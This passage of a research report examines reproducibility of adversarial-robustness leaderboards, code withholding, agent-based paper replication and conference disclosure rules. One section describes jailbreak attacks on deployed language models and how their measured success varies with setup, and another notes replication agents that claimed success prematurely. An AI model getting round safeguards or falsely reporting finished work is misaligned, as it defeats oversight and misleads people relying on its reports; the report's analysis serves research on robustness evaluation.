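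The invented group from the first section trained its model five times, scored 62.6%, 62.9%, 63.0%, 63.2% and 64.0%, and submitted the best result. Someone who trains the model once should expect the average, 63.14%. Someone who trains it twice and keeps the better result should expect 63.45%, the average of the better scores in the ten possible pairs. Only someone who trains it five times should expect a score close to the one listed. A rival method that scored 63.6% in a single run would rank below this entry, even though it beat the 63.14% expected from a single run of the group's method.

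Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the original estimator of such a curve from a few runs is biased, found that it tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased one. An estimate can be too low if the calculation allows the same run to count twice. In the example, that would lower the figure for two runs from 63.45% to 63.39%. The error is small here and does not affect the case for reporting the curve.

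The curve requires the result of every run, including the four that the hypothetical group did not report. Training code would not reveal those results, because it does not record how often the group ran it. It would let other people do their own runs, if they can afford them.

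## How often is code withheld, and does releasing it make results reproducible?

Nobody seems to have counted how many robustness leaderboard entries come with training code. The closest figure comes from Pang and colleagues, who compared the settings of 21 adversarial-training methods and could link to code for 18 of them. Researchers in neighbouring fields have done much larger counts, and some also tried to run the code or to rebuild the results without it.

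### Machine learning at security conferences

The closest evidence to robustness research comes from computer security. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) collected 744 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They included every paper they could find whose authors had trained a machine-learning model and reported how well it performed. The sample mixes adversarial machine learning with topics such as malware detection and password guessing, and the study gives no separate figures for adversarial work.

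Code was available for 298 papers (40%). This count is generous because the team also searched the web and the authors' own sites for code that the papers did not link to. About 1% of the papers promised code that never appeared or linked to an empty repository.

Olszewski and colleagues then tried to run all 298 sets of code. They followed the authors' instructions, spent at most an hour fixing problems, and stopped any training after ten hours. They counted a result as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published figure. Of the 298 sets, 56% did not run, 20% ran and matched the paper, 4% ran but gave different results, and the rest ran but lacked the arguments or outputs needed for a comparison. In total, they reproduced 59 of the 744 papers, or 8%.

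Most of these failures were software problems, which are weak evidence about whether the published numbers were right. The most common obstacle was old software packages that no longer installed. The code produced a comparable number in 70 cases, and that number matched the published one in 59 of them. Code can also stop working after someone has checked it. The team retested 19 papers whose code a conference had reviewed in 2022, and could confirm the reviewers' ratings for 15.

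The 20% figure probably understates what an outsider with more time could achieve. Only 17% of the code came with a trained model. When researchers had released only training code, the team tested whatever ten hours of training had produced, even if the original training had taken months.

The papers often did not describe their models in enough detail to substitute for code. Of the 744 papers, 312 described all of the model's settings, 165 described some, and 267 described none.

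### How common sharing has become

Code sharing in AI research has grown quickly. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Among the empirical papers, the share with a link to code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) retrieved code for 87 of 100 randomly sampled empirical papers from NeurIPS 2025.

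A paper that links to code may not have released all of it, though. Coakley and colleagues did not open the links, and they counted partial code the same as complete code. By that standard, DeepMind's first release of robust networks would have counted as open code, although it included no training code. Iversen and colleagues looked inside the repositories, using an AI system that traces each reported result to the code that produced it. The system found code for every traced result in 8% of the papers.

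Authors elsewhere in AI also tend to release different things from the groups on RobustBench. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) classified 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025 by what outsiders could actually download. A third came with code, data and weights, while 44% had code but no weights. RobustBench requires the weights but not the training code, so it encourages groups to release weights without code.

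### Two studies that seem to disagree

Two replication studies of AI research reached apparently opposite conclusions about the value of code.

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, selected 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 to reproduce, but dropped eight that needed data or hardware they could not get. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. They reproduced at least part of six of the seven papers with public code and data, and of five of the 15 with only public data.

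Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to reimplement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 and succeeded with 162. Whether a paper's code had been released made no statistically significant difference to the success rate (p = 0.213).

The two results don't contradict each other, because Raff did not use the released code. He worked from the papers alone and excluded any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding. His comparison therefore concerns whether authors who release code also write papers that are easier to reproduce from the text. Raff thought such authors might explain more because they care more about reproducibility, or explain less because they leave the details to the code. Gundersen and colleagues used the code when they had it, so their comparison is closer to what an outsider wants to know before starting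 work.

| Study | Papers tried | What the outsiders used | Limit on effort | What counted as success | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olszewski and colleagues | 298 | Authors' code | 1 hour of fixes, 10 hours of training | Within 5% of the published figure | 20% |
| Gundersen and colleagues | 7 | Paper, code and data | 40 hours of work | At least one experiment agrees | 86% |
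| Gundersen and colleagues | 15 | Paper and data | 40 hours of work | At least one experiment agrees | 33% |
| Raff | 255 | Paper, sometimes with the authors' help | None | At least 75% of the claims hold | 64% |

Success rates also depend heavily on the sample and the definition of success. Raff's success rate without code is almost twice that of Gundersen and colleagues, even though Raff's definition of success was stricter. One reason is that Raff had more time. Raff's longest successful attempt spanned four and a half years, whereas Gundersen and colleagues ran out of time on 12 of their 22 papers. Many of the papers Raff tried to reproduce also described well-known algorithms that were already explained in lecture notes and elsewhere. Excluding papers when Raff had looked at the code probably raised the rate as well, since someone who is stuck is more likely to look.

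Unlike Gundersen and colleagues, who chose not to ask for help, Raff contacted authors about 50 papers. Reimplementation succeeded in 22 of the 26 cases where they replied and in one of the 24 where they did not. Authors with a sound and well-documented method may be more willing to answer, so the replies may not explain the whole difference. Still, it is the largest difference in any of these studies, and it suggests that much of what a reimplementer needs is in the authors' memories or files.

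The gap between 86% and 20% for papers with code has similar causes. Gundersen and colleagues could spend days on a paper and wrote missing pieces themselves. They also defined success leniently. In one of the six successes, they completed only one of ten experiments, and they did not complete all the experiments for any paper that came with code.

### Why neither study proves cause

Authors decide whether to release code, and those who do may differ in other ways. They may be more careful, or use simpler methods that are easy to rebuild without the code. Gundersen and colleagues cannot separate these explanations from the effect of having the code. Their sample is also small. If code made no difference, a split at least as uneven as six of seven against five of 15 would still occur about one time in 16, by Fisher's exact test.

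Raff's null result has the opposite problem, since the two effects that Raff describes could both be real and cancel out. Neither study can show what would happen if a leaderboard required code from authors who would otherwise have withheld it, because those authors might release something barely usable.

This uncertainty carries over into a more optimistic estimate by Coakley and colleagues, who put the share of reproducible AI papers at 64% in 2024. They did not test any papers. They took the two success rates from Gundersen and colleagues and weighted them by how many papers shared code and data (64%) or used open data without sharing code (27%):

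$$0.64 \times 0.86 + 0.27 \times 0.33 \approx 0.64 .$$

The calculation assumes that a link to code in 2024 helps reproduction as much as working code did for seven famous papers from the 2010s. Coakley and colleagues call their estimate highly uncertain, and Olszewski and colleagues' study suggests that 86% is far too high for an outsider with limited time.

A proper experiment would give the same papers to several teams and randomly choose which teams see the code. Using people for this on a large scale is too expensive. AI agents are cheaper and don't remember the code from earlier attempts, though they may have seen it in training.

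### Can AI agents do without the code?

Withheld code would matter much less if AI agents could rebuild any method from its description. These agents are language models that can write programs, run them and respond to the results. Researchers have been testing this ability since at least 2025, when the benchmark PaperBench gave agents 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code. Its graders marked each attempt against a detailed rubric that the papers' authors had helped write.

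RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues' benchmark of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, is more useful here because it includes papers with and without code. For each paper, the researchers decided in advance on one result to reproduce, a tolerance and a limit on GPU time. They chose the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the paper's main claim. A separate language model then graded each attempt from its logs and outputs, and its grades mostly matched those of human graders.

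| What the original authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| Data only | 33 | 5 (15%) |

Success rates were clearly lower for papers with missing code. For the strongest agent overall, the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the first two was not. The groups contain different papers, however, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one by Gundersen and colleagues. AutoExperiment, a benchmark that Salunkhe and colleagues describe, comes closer to a controlled test because it presents the same paper with different amounts of its code. It hides up to five functions from the working code of four papers.

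The low rates in RECLAIM are partly due to how the agents worked. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most agents gave up or claimed success too early. In 38 of the 132 attempts without code, the main failure was that the agent implemented the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, a habit that looks fixable. Salunkhe and colleagues also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the results probably understate what the best agents can do.

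Other work supports the view that agents are improving at replicating papers. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained a fairly small model to replicate papers, and it outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on held-out papers. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, had an agent list a paper's claims as targets and record evidence for each. According to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, twelve runs on four papers matched all 158 targets. The four papers are from scientific machine learning, where a typical claim is that an error stays below 5%, which is much easier to confirm than a half-point lead on a leaderboard. Repeated runs still differed in how closely they matched the published numbers.

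Larger tests have had less encouraging results, even when code was available. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports on a test by SAI, a group co-founded by University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan. SAI started with the 168 papers selected for talks at the 2026 ICML conference (fewer than 1% of submissions), of which 104 had public code. It completed 105 reproductions, and in only eight did more than 80% of the paper's claims hold up. Common causes of failure included broken code, missing files and incomplete instructions, much as in the security study.

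That same summer, 1,221 volunteers with coding agents examined 2,226 papers from that conference. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) counts 266 of them (12%) as fully reproduced. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some apparent refutations turned out to be wrong. An agent's failure to reproduce a paper is therefore weak evidence against it, at least until a person has looked at why the attempt failed.

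### What an agent cannot recover

Better agents will write fewer bugs and check their work more often. They still cannot read a setting that the authors never wrote down.

An agent can guess such a setting and test the guess. This works well when a test takes minutes, but in adversarial training a single test can take weeks. If a paper omits three settings with three plausible values each, there are 27 combinations to try. At Debenedetti and colleagues' estimate of 16 days per run, trying them all would take about 432 days on a machine with four V100 GPUs. An agent could search on a smaller network first, but the best settings for a small network may not be the best for a large one.

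Success would also be hard to interpret. If an agent tries 27 combinations of settings and finds one that matches the published score, it has shown that the method can reach that score with enough tuning, but not that the original experiment used those settings or that the method would beat a rival tuned just as hard. If the agent used the test images to choose the combination, part of the score is also luck.

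Private data is an even greater obstacle. No agent, however capable, could have reconstructed DeepMind's own selection of web photographs from its description. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers with inaccessible data or other blocked materials before starting, so their success rates do not reflect this problem.

The cost of training also limits reproduction. Salunkhe and colleagues limited their benchmark to experiments that need at most 96 hours on one H100, a much newer GPU than the V100. The 16-day run takes more than 1,500 V100-hours, so an H100 would have to be at least 16 times as fast to finish it within that limit. The fifth-ranked network on RobustBench trained for five times as many epochs, so the H100 would have to be 80 times as fast. The ICML volunteers had less compute. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the first 750 to apply could each get $20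 of GPU credit, enough for ten H100-hours at the price Salunkhe and colleagues assume. SAI's reproductions cost a median of about $8,900, and 17 papers cost more than $100,000 each.

The agents in RECLAIM left most of their computing time unused, so it did not limit them. On the papers with the largest time allowances, they used about 6% of the time and succeeded in one of 48 attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that papers that need more computing are also more complicated. Raff similarly could not reproduce any of the papers that needed a computing cluster, despite having access to one. Adversarial training of a large network takes a lot of computing and is sensitive to details, so agents are likely to do worse on it than they do on average.

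### How much of this applies to robustness leaderboards

The success rates above would be misleading if applied directly to RobustBench, because the studies' tolerances are too wide. Olszewski and colleagues accepted results within 5% of the published figure. If that means 5% of the figure itself, a rebuild of RobustBench's top model could score 70.02% instead of 73.71% and still pass, even though that score would have ranked sixth in April 2026. Raff accepted results within 10% as a last resort. By that rule, even Debenedetti and colleagues' failed rebuild would count as a success.

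The limits on effort can cause the opposite error, where a team concludes that working code has failed. Ten hours is less than 3% of a 16-day training run, so a team that followed Olszewski and colleagues' procedure would test a barely trained network.

Reproduction is easier in some ways in robustness research because the main datasets are public, AutoAttack gives nearly the same score every time, and the checkpoint is usually available. A person or agent who rebuilds a leaderboard entry without the training code can at least confirm the architecture and image preprocessing by running the original network. None of the three groups in RECLAIM matches this situation, where more than the paper is available but not everything.

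For now, agents may be more useful for reading released code than for replacing unreleased code. Iversen and colleagues' system compared 87 NeurIPS papers with their repositories and reported 609 discrepancies, including many where the code did something different from what the paper described. When eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings, they judged only 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. The volunteers at ICML likewise found a paper whose loss function differed from the one in its code. A similar check of a leaderboard entry could reveal an unreported weight decay or a different rule for choosing the checkpoint, without anyone having to train a network, but only if the training code is available.

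## Why do authors withhold training code, and do the reasons hold?

RobustBench lets entrants keep their training code private, and nobody seems to have surveyed them about why they do. Researchers elsewhere have given reasons in print: the code depends on a company's internal systems, the data is private, the model has commercial value, or disclosure would help attackers. Cleaning up code also takes time and brings little credit. Some of these reasons are good, but they often justify withholding the data or the trained model rather than the training code.

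### The dispute over a breast-cancer screening model

The most detailed public argument about withheld code comes from medical AI. In January 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google Health published a paper in *Nature* on a system of three neural networks for detecting breast cancer in X-ray images, and reported that it outperformed radiologists in specific settings. They did not release the training code, citing its "large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware", and said their written description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work.

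Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) disputed this in the same journal that October, in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They looked for six basic training settings for each of the three networks. For one network, only the batch size was unclear. For the other two, the original paper omitted the learning rate, its schedule, the length of training and the settings for the random alterations made to training images. Such settings can change a robustness score by several percentage points.

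In their reply, McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020) thanked the critics for pointing out the missing settings and published them in an addendum, along with more detail about the image alterations. They still declined to release the code or the model. Their arguments concern different things:

| Argument in the reply | What it is a reason to withhold |
| --- | --- |
| One of the two datasets came from an American hospital system, and Google does not own it | Data |
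| Releasing patients' images widely changes the balance of risks and benefits for them | Data |
| Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, and people could misuse it without oversight | Model |
| Nobody has settled who is liable when medical AI causes harm | Model |
| A network's weights may reveal information about its training data | Model |
| Developing medical technology "must remain a sustainable venture" | Model, and perhaps training code |
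| The unpublished code mostly moves data around and coordinates internal computers | Training code |

Only the last argument is specifically about training code. Most RobustBench entrants have already published their weights and so have taken any risk that comes with releasing the model. The other arguments therefore cannot explain why the code is missing.

The Google authors declared that they own stock in the company, and three of the critics declared paid or advisory roles at medical-AI firms.

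### Code that depends on internal systems

Outsiders can read code even when internal dependencies prevent them from running it. Haibe-Kains and colleagues suggested packaging the code with the software it needs. If that was too difficult, Google could still have published the code and its documentation, with a small artificial dataset to show how to prepare new images. Even code that ran only at Google would probably have contained the missing learning rates.

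McKinney and colleagues answered that most of their work was built on open-source components that Google had already released, including the network architectures. They described the rest as "of scant scientific value". They may be right, but outsiders cannot check. The authors had also considered their written description sufficient, but it omitted the learning rates for two of the three networks. People who have worked on a pipeline for months easily forget which details a stranger would need. In adversarial training, one such detail is the batch-normalisation mode, which readers can often find only in the code.

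The robustness literature suggests that internal dependencies make releasing training code harder but not impossible. DeepMind, also part of Google, published its training pipeline after a nine-month delay, though it has not said how much of that time went into separating the code from internal systems.

*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a large-scale evaluation of Google's mammography system across several screening services. For a hospital, such an evaluation is more useful than training code because it tests how well the system works on new patients. But this kind of re-evaluation cannot show whether another group could build the system from the 2020 paper.

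### Data that authors cannot share

Privacy is a strong reason for withholding medical images. The hospital's review board had approved sharing de-identified images with one trusted partner, and that approval did not allow the partner to put them online. Google's other dataset, from Britain, was already open to any researcher who applied, and another group had published results on it by the time of the reply.

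Haibe-Kains and colleagues accepted that some data has to stay private and that the paper had properly disclosed this limitation. But they objected to withholding code for the same reason, writing that privacy concerns should not "distract from the requirement to release code". They pointed to genomics, where researchers have shared complex pipelines and sensitive datasets for decades under rules that journals and funders enforce.

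Training code normally loads and alters images but doesn't contain them. An author may have to remove file paths or a patient identifier left in a comment, but that is much less work than anonymising a dataset. DeepMind, for example, published its pipeline but withheld its selection from the withdrawn Tiny Images collection.

Private data is rarely a problem on RobustBench, because most of the main CIFAR-10 entries use the public training set, either alone or with generated images that authors can usually share.

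Weights are a harder case because a network may memorise parts of its training data. Haibe-Kains and colleagues suggested differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit how much any single person's record can influence the result. These techniques have to be applied during training and often lower accuracy, so they are not a simple fix for a finished model. This privacy concern matters little for CIFAR-10, because its training images are already public.

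### Commercial value

Commercial value is a real reason to withhold a pipeline. A company that spent years developing a medical product would give competitors a head start by releasing it. McKinney and colleagues compared their situation with that of drug and medical device companies.

The comparison only partly helps them. A patent lets a drug company stop others from copying its product for a limited time, but the company has to publish how to make the drug. A company that relies on secrecy publishes no such description. Haibe-Kains and colleagues argued that withholding key materials turned the paper from a scientific publication into "a promotion of a closed technology". This is too harsh, since the paper described the method at length and the authors later filled some of the gaps. But the critics are right that a company can keep its method secret without presenting it as a result that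 others can verify and build on.

The commercial argument is weaker for image-robustness leaderboards, because a classifier that sorts tiny photographs into ten classes has no obvious market. The training pipeline could be worth more, since a company might use it to train robust networks for its products. But several of the groups with the most computing power have published their pipelines, including DeepMind and Bartoldson et al., whose network leads the ranking.

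### The work of cleaning up code

Research code is often a collection of half-finished experiments, and authors who publish it may have to answer questions about it for years. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a critique of safety tests for language models, says that academia does not recognise the work of developing and maintaining shared software enough to justify the sustained effort. It also says that researchers keep writing their own code because common toolkits can be inflexible, unreliable and too complicated, and have no guarantee of maintenance.

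Authors who skip the work of preparing their training code for release shift it onto others. Beyer and colleagues make the same point about researchers who save computation by testing on their own small subset of a dataset. Anyone who wants a fair comparison then has to rerun the earlier methods on that subset, and sometimes retrain the models, so the field as a whole uses more computation. Similarly, an author would have to prepare the training code only once, but when it is unpublished, every group that wants to use the method has to rebuild it separately.

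Authors can also release code without cleaning it. In the security study by Olszewski and colleagues, more than half of the published code did not run, but a reader can still find a setting such as the weight decay in a program that crashes. The original messy script may even be better than a tidy rewrite for checking a published result, because rewriting can introduce changes. Carlini and colleagues similarly warn that if authors release a different model from the one they tested, other researchers' results may not match the published numbers. The only convenience they ask for is a single command that runs the complete defence on an input.

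Lack of time is therefore a poor reason to withhold code, since authors who are short of time can reasonably publish it untidy and without promising support.

### Would disclosure help attackers?

Security engineers have long assumed that attackers will find out how a system works. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. The key should be the only secret because its owner can replace it in seconds if it leaks, whereas replacing a whole design can take years.

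Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to defences against adversarial inputs. They allow a defender to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot learn it by querying the system. Random numbers that a defence draws afresh for each input qualify, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. A training pipeline does not qualify because replacing it would mean devising a new method and training a new network, which can take weeks.

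Robustness benchmarks apply the principle in their rules by assuming that the attacker knows the complete model, which is called the white-box assumption. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) says the main reason for this assumption is that white-box attacks are the strongest and so measure robustness most accurately. It adds that researchers could adopt the assumption widely only because authors published their defences and models.

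Training code gives very little to an attacker who already has the architecture and weights, because these determine the network's output for every possible image. The code might still help someone think of a better attack. But if that attack lowered the measured robust accuracy, the old figure was too high, so an author who withholds training code to protect a RobustBench score is preserving an overestimate.

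Kerckhoffs's principle does not require anyone to publish, however. A company can design a defence that would survive disclosure and still keep it secret to make attackers work harder. This is sensible when a product faces real attackers. It becomes a problem when the company also wants outsiders to trust the defence's measured robustness, because they cannot tell how much of it depends on the secrecy.

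### Defences of deployed language models

This problem is most serious for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their developers try to stop them from helping with harmful requests, while attackers look for inputs that get around the safeguards. The defence often combines a model trained to refuse such requests with separate filters on its inputs and outputs.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 cited competition and safety as reasons for omitting the architecture, training data and training method. Both reasons are stronger for GPT-4 than for the models on RobustBench, since GPT-4 is the company's main product and a successful attack can produce harmful material instead of a mislabelled photograph. A filter also comes closer than a training pipeline to meeting Carlini and colleagues' first condition, because a company can replace it fairly quickly. It is less likely to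 meet the second, because anyone with an account can send inputs and learn from the responses.

Withholding training code makes research much harder. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts current research with earlier robustness research, in which people knew a model's architecture, training data and training pipeline. Two of the paper's four authors work at the AI company Anthropic. Companies now often update their models without announcing it, so researchers may not know which version they tested. If an attack stops working a month later, the model may have become more robust, or the company may have added a filter for that particular attack. Rando and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot reliably compare possible defences under these conditions.

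RobustBench's maintainers at least have a fixed file to test. For a closed language model, even re-evaluation, the easiest of the three checks, may be impossible once the company changes the system.

Undisclosed details of the setup can also affect a comparison. Beyer and colleagues ran one standard attack against the openly available model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while varying details that papers often leave out, such as the formatting of the conversation and the numerical precision of the weights. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, so a few points of this range could be chance. But without the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, the success rate fell to 47%, a drop far too large to be chance. Outsiders who rebuild a company's defence with the wrong setup could easily attribute such a difference to the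 defence itself.

Scoring adds more uncertainty. Researchers usually have another language model judge whether a response is harmful. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million responses and found biases of up to 24% between models, so the choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Schwinn and colleagues note that some judges are proprietary models that may change over time.

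Companies can support their claims with private tests, but then readers have to trust them. Beyer and colleagues examined a 2024 paper in which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the company's o1 model was better than existing models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. They estimated the results on two public test sets by measuring the bars and points in a figure. On harmful requests, o1 was right on 274 of 313 prompts and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 247, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. On harmless requests that sound harmful, the scores were 232 and 222 out of 250. Treating the two results as independent samples gives

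$$z = \frac{0.928-0.888}{\sqrt{0.908\times 0.092\times \frac{2}{250}}} \approx 1.5 ,$$

where 0.908 is the average of the two success rates. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in eight, so the public data does not establish that o1 was better on both counts. Beyer and colleagues still consider the paper's conclusion sound, but only because OpenAI also tested the models on larger internal datasets. Outsiders cannot repeat those tests.

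Releasing each model's result on each prompt might have made the public comparison more informative, without revealing anything about how either model was trained. Both models answered the same 250 prompts, so the uncertainty depends on how many prompts only one model got right, as it does for two classifiers tested on the same images. A lead of ten would be convincing if there were about 20 such prompts, but not if there were 46, the most these scores allow. Finding the actual number requires the per-prompt results. Haibe-Kains and colleagues similarly asked medical researchers with private images to publish the model's predictions and the correct labels, so that others can at least redo the statistics.

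Schwinn and colleagues recommend that academics focus on reproducible work with open models instead of pursuing record results against proprietary ones. That would make defences easier to compare, but it would not show how well the systems most people use are protected.

### What authors can release instead

The addendum to the breast-cancer paper shows that authors can publish settings even if they publish nothing else. A settings file saved by the training program is more reliable than a list typed into a paper afterwards. It would probably show, for example, which of the two training lengths DeepMind published for the same network is right. But the file contains only what the programmers made adjustable, so it would not reveal a bug or a batch-normalisation mode written directly into the code.

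Training logs help researchers find where a rebuild goes wrong. With DeepMind's log, Debenedetti and colleagues could have compared their failed rebuild with the original after about a day of training instead of more than two weeks, and might have noticed the difference then. Logs of all runs would also show whether the authors had submitted the luckiest one, although they could leave some runs out.

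If authors release their code but not their data, outsiders can still run the pipeline on their own images. If they get a lower score, they will not know whether the change of data caused it. But they can test whether the paper's new idea helps by training with and without it on the same substitute data.

When none of this can be public, Haibe-Kains and colleagues propose giving some highly trained, independent investigators access to the private data to verify the analysis. RobustBench's maintainers already do something similar when they score a checkpoint and keep it private. Developers of language models also let outside partners and government safety institutes test their systems. These checks can make a claim more credible, but they don't let other researchers build on the method. Auditors who can only query a finished model can check its score, but they need the training code and logs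 to check how the company trained it.

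## What disclosure rules have been proposed, and what would each have caught?

Several organisations have published rules on what researchers should release with a result, but none seems to require training code for entry to a robustness leaderboard. No proposal from 2025 or 2026 seems to require it either. The large machine-learning conferences encourage authors to release code but accept papers without it. MLPerf Training, a benchmark of training speed, has the strictest rule. Its organisers publish every entrant's training code.

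The rules can be compared by which of four failures they would expose: a score inflated by a weak attack, a training setting missing from the paper, training data that outsiders cannot get, and a score taken from the best of many runs.

### Advice to authors of defences

In their 2019 guide to testing defences, Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the full source code, the exact model, a single-command script and an installation guide that lists every dependency. They count failing to release these, like failing to try adaptive attacks, among the severe flaws that can invalidate a robustness claim.

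Carlini and colleagues want defences released so that outsiders can attack them. They expect even careful evaluations to contain subtle mistakes, and they consider release one of the best ways to get those mistakes found eventually. They therefore want authors to report every attack setting, but their checklist doesn't mention training settings or the number of training runs. The "full source code" they ask for ought to include the training code, but an author could provide the installation guide and the script with evaluation code alone, as DeepMind nearly did in its first release.

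One item on the checklist, the ablation study, does depend on training code. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing versions of a defence with individual components removed, and removing a term from the training loss means retraining the model with a working pipeline.

The advice is voluntary, and nobody checks who follows it. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item, and that some of the strongest defences of the time, including Mądry and colleagues' network, did not satisfy them all. RobustBench has since made part of the advice compulsory by requiring the model checkpoint.

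### What the main conferences require

Most robustness papers appear at machine-learning conferences, which could in principle refuse papers without code. NeurIPS has the most detailed rules. Its 2026 template contains a checklist of 16 questions, which authors answer with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and a short justification. The organisers reject papers without the checklist before review and publish the answers with each accepted paper. Five of the questions bear on retraining:

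- **Reproducibility.** Authors must offer some reasonable way to reproduce or verify the main results, which need not be code.
- **Code and data.** If authors release code, they should give the exact commands and software environment, with scripts for the baselines as well as the new method.
- **Settings.** Authors should specify all training and test details needed to understand the results, including how they chose the settings.
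- **Error bars.** Authors should state which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the initial weights or the split of the data.
- **Computation.** Authors should give the computation for each run and the total, and disclose whether the project used more than the paper reports, for example on failed experiments.

NeurIPS reviewers cannot reject a paper "simply for not including code, unless this is central to the contribution". The only example NeurIPS gives of such a contribution is a new open-source benchmark. This suggests that the exception applies only when the code itself is the contribution, though someone could argue that training code is just as central to a paper about a training method.

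The reproducibility question leaves a similar gap. NeurIPS accepts access to a new model as a way of verifying it, but authors who contribute a new algorithm should make clear how to reproduce it. A typical RobustBench paper presents both a record-breaking network and a training method. Its authors could answer "yes" by pointing to the public checkpoint, even though the checkpoint does not let anyone reproduce the method.

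Enforcement is weak. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its handbook for authors and reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection. Reviewers are also told they do not have to read the supplementary material, and nobody has to run the code. The template's definition of "N/A" also covers information that is "not available", even though the code question reserves that answer for papers without experiments requiring code. The broader definition would make it hard to object to an answer like the "NA" that Chen and colleagues gave.

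NeurIPS has a separate code policy, which strongly encourages authors to submit the training and evaluation code behind their main experimental results. If the code can't run on its own, authors have to explain why. Acceptable reasons include specialised hardware and commercial libraries, as long as the libraries don't contain the algorithm the paper claims as its contribution. Google's researchers cited dependence on internal tools as a reason for withholding the code of their breast-cancer model. By the logic of this policy, that dependence would justify submitting code that outsiders can't run, but not withholding it altogether.

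NeurIPS limits the supplementary file to 100 megabytes. A WRN-28-10 checkpoint takes up 146 megabytes (36.5 million parameters at the usual four bytes each), so authors would have to compress it heavily or link to it separately. A training pipeline of a few thousand lines fits easily. NeurIPS reviewers are therefore more likely to receive the training code than the weights. RobustBench's maintainers receive the weights but usually not the code.

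Under the handbook's code of ethics, authors also should not use datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except for audits or critical assessment. This rule covers 80 Million Tiny Images, which DeepMind used for its October 2020 record. The exception would probably allow someone to retrain that network to check the published score, but not to use the images for a new entry. The rule discourages new entries that rely on withdrawn data, but it does not make the old data available.

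Other conferences have shorter rules. ICML encourages authors to submit code and says its availability "will be taken into account in the decision-making process". It does not specify how much weight this carries, and reviewers decide for themselves whether to open the code. ICML publishes the supplementary material of every accepted paper, so authors who show their code to reviewers cannot withhold it after acceptance. NeurIPS reviewers keep the code confidential, and the organisers encourage but do not require authors to release it after acceptance, so authors there can still withhold it.

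In its 2027 guidelines, ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, encourages authors to provide code and recommends an optional paragraph on reproducibility, but it requires a statement on the use of AI tools. AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, also makes the link to code optional.

IJCAI, a general AI conference, accepts papers without code if the results are "reproducible in principle", meaning someone could reimplement the algorithm from the description. Reviewers can't easily judge this by reading. Most would probably have accepted DeepMind's long description as sufficient, yet Debenedetti and colleagues' rebuild fell short even with the help of the released code.

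Voluntary rules may still have had some effect. According to Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020), the share of accepted NeurIPS papers that came with code rose from 50% in 2018 to about 75% in 2019. NeurIPS introduced a compulsory reproducibility checklist between the two conferences. Code sharing was already becoming more common across AI research, so the checklist probably accounts for only part of the increase.

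### Checklists that name training code

Joelle Pineau, then a research director at Facebook, wrote the checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. The version hosted by McGill University says shared code should include five items: the software dependencies, training code, evaluation code, trained models, and a table of results with the exact command that produces each one. The checklist also covers the range of settings that authors tried, how they chose the best, and the exact number of training and evaluation runs. An honest count of runs would expose a score chosen from many. NeurIPS has since adopted its own checklist, and the 2026 version has no question about the number of runs.

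The five items for shared code are also known as the ML Code Completeness Checklist, which the website Papers with Code published in April 2020. The site's *Tips for Publishing Research Code* (2020) explains the training item in more detail than any of the conference rules: authors should provide a script that can produce the paper's main results, including the hyperparameters "and any tricks that were used". That wording would cover details like the batch-normalisation mode. NeurIPS adopted the checklist as a recommendation, not a requirement.

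Papers with Code supported the checklist with data on GitHub stars, which users of the code-hosting site give to bookmark projects they like. Its staff took a random quarter of the official code repositories for NeurIPS 2019 papers and marked which of the five checklist items each contained. Repositories with all five had a median of 196 stars. Stars do not measure whether anyone reproduced a result, and well-known projects can attract them for other reasons. The sample includes PyTorch, a general software framework with more than 36,000 stars, as the code for a single paper.

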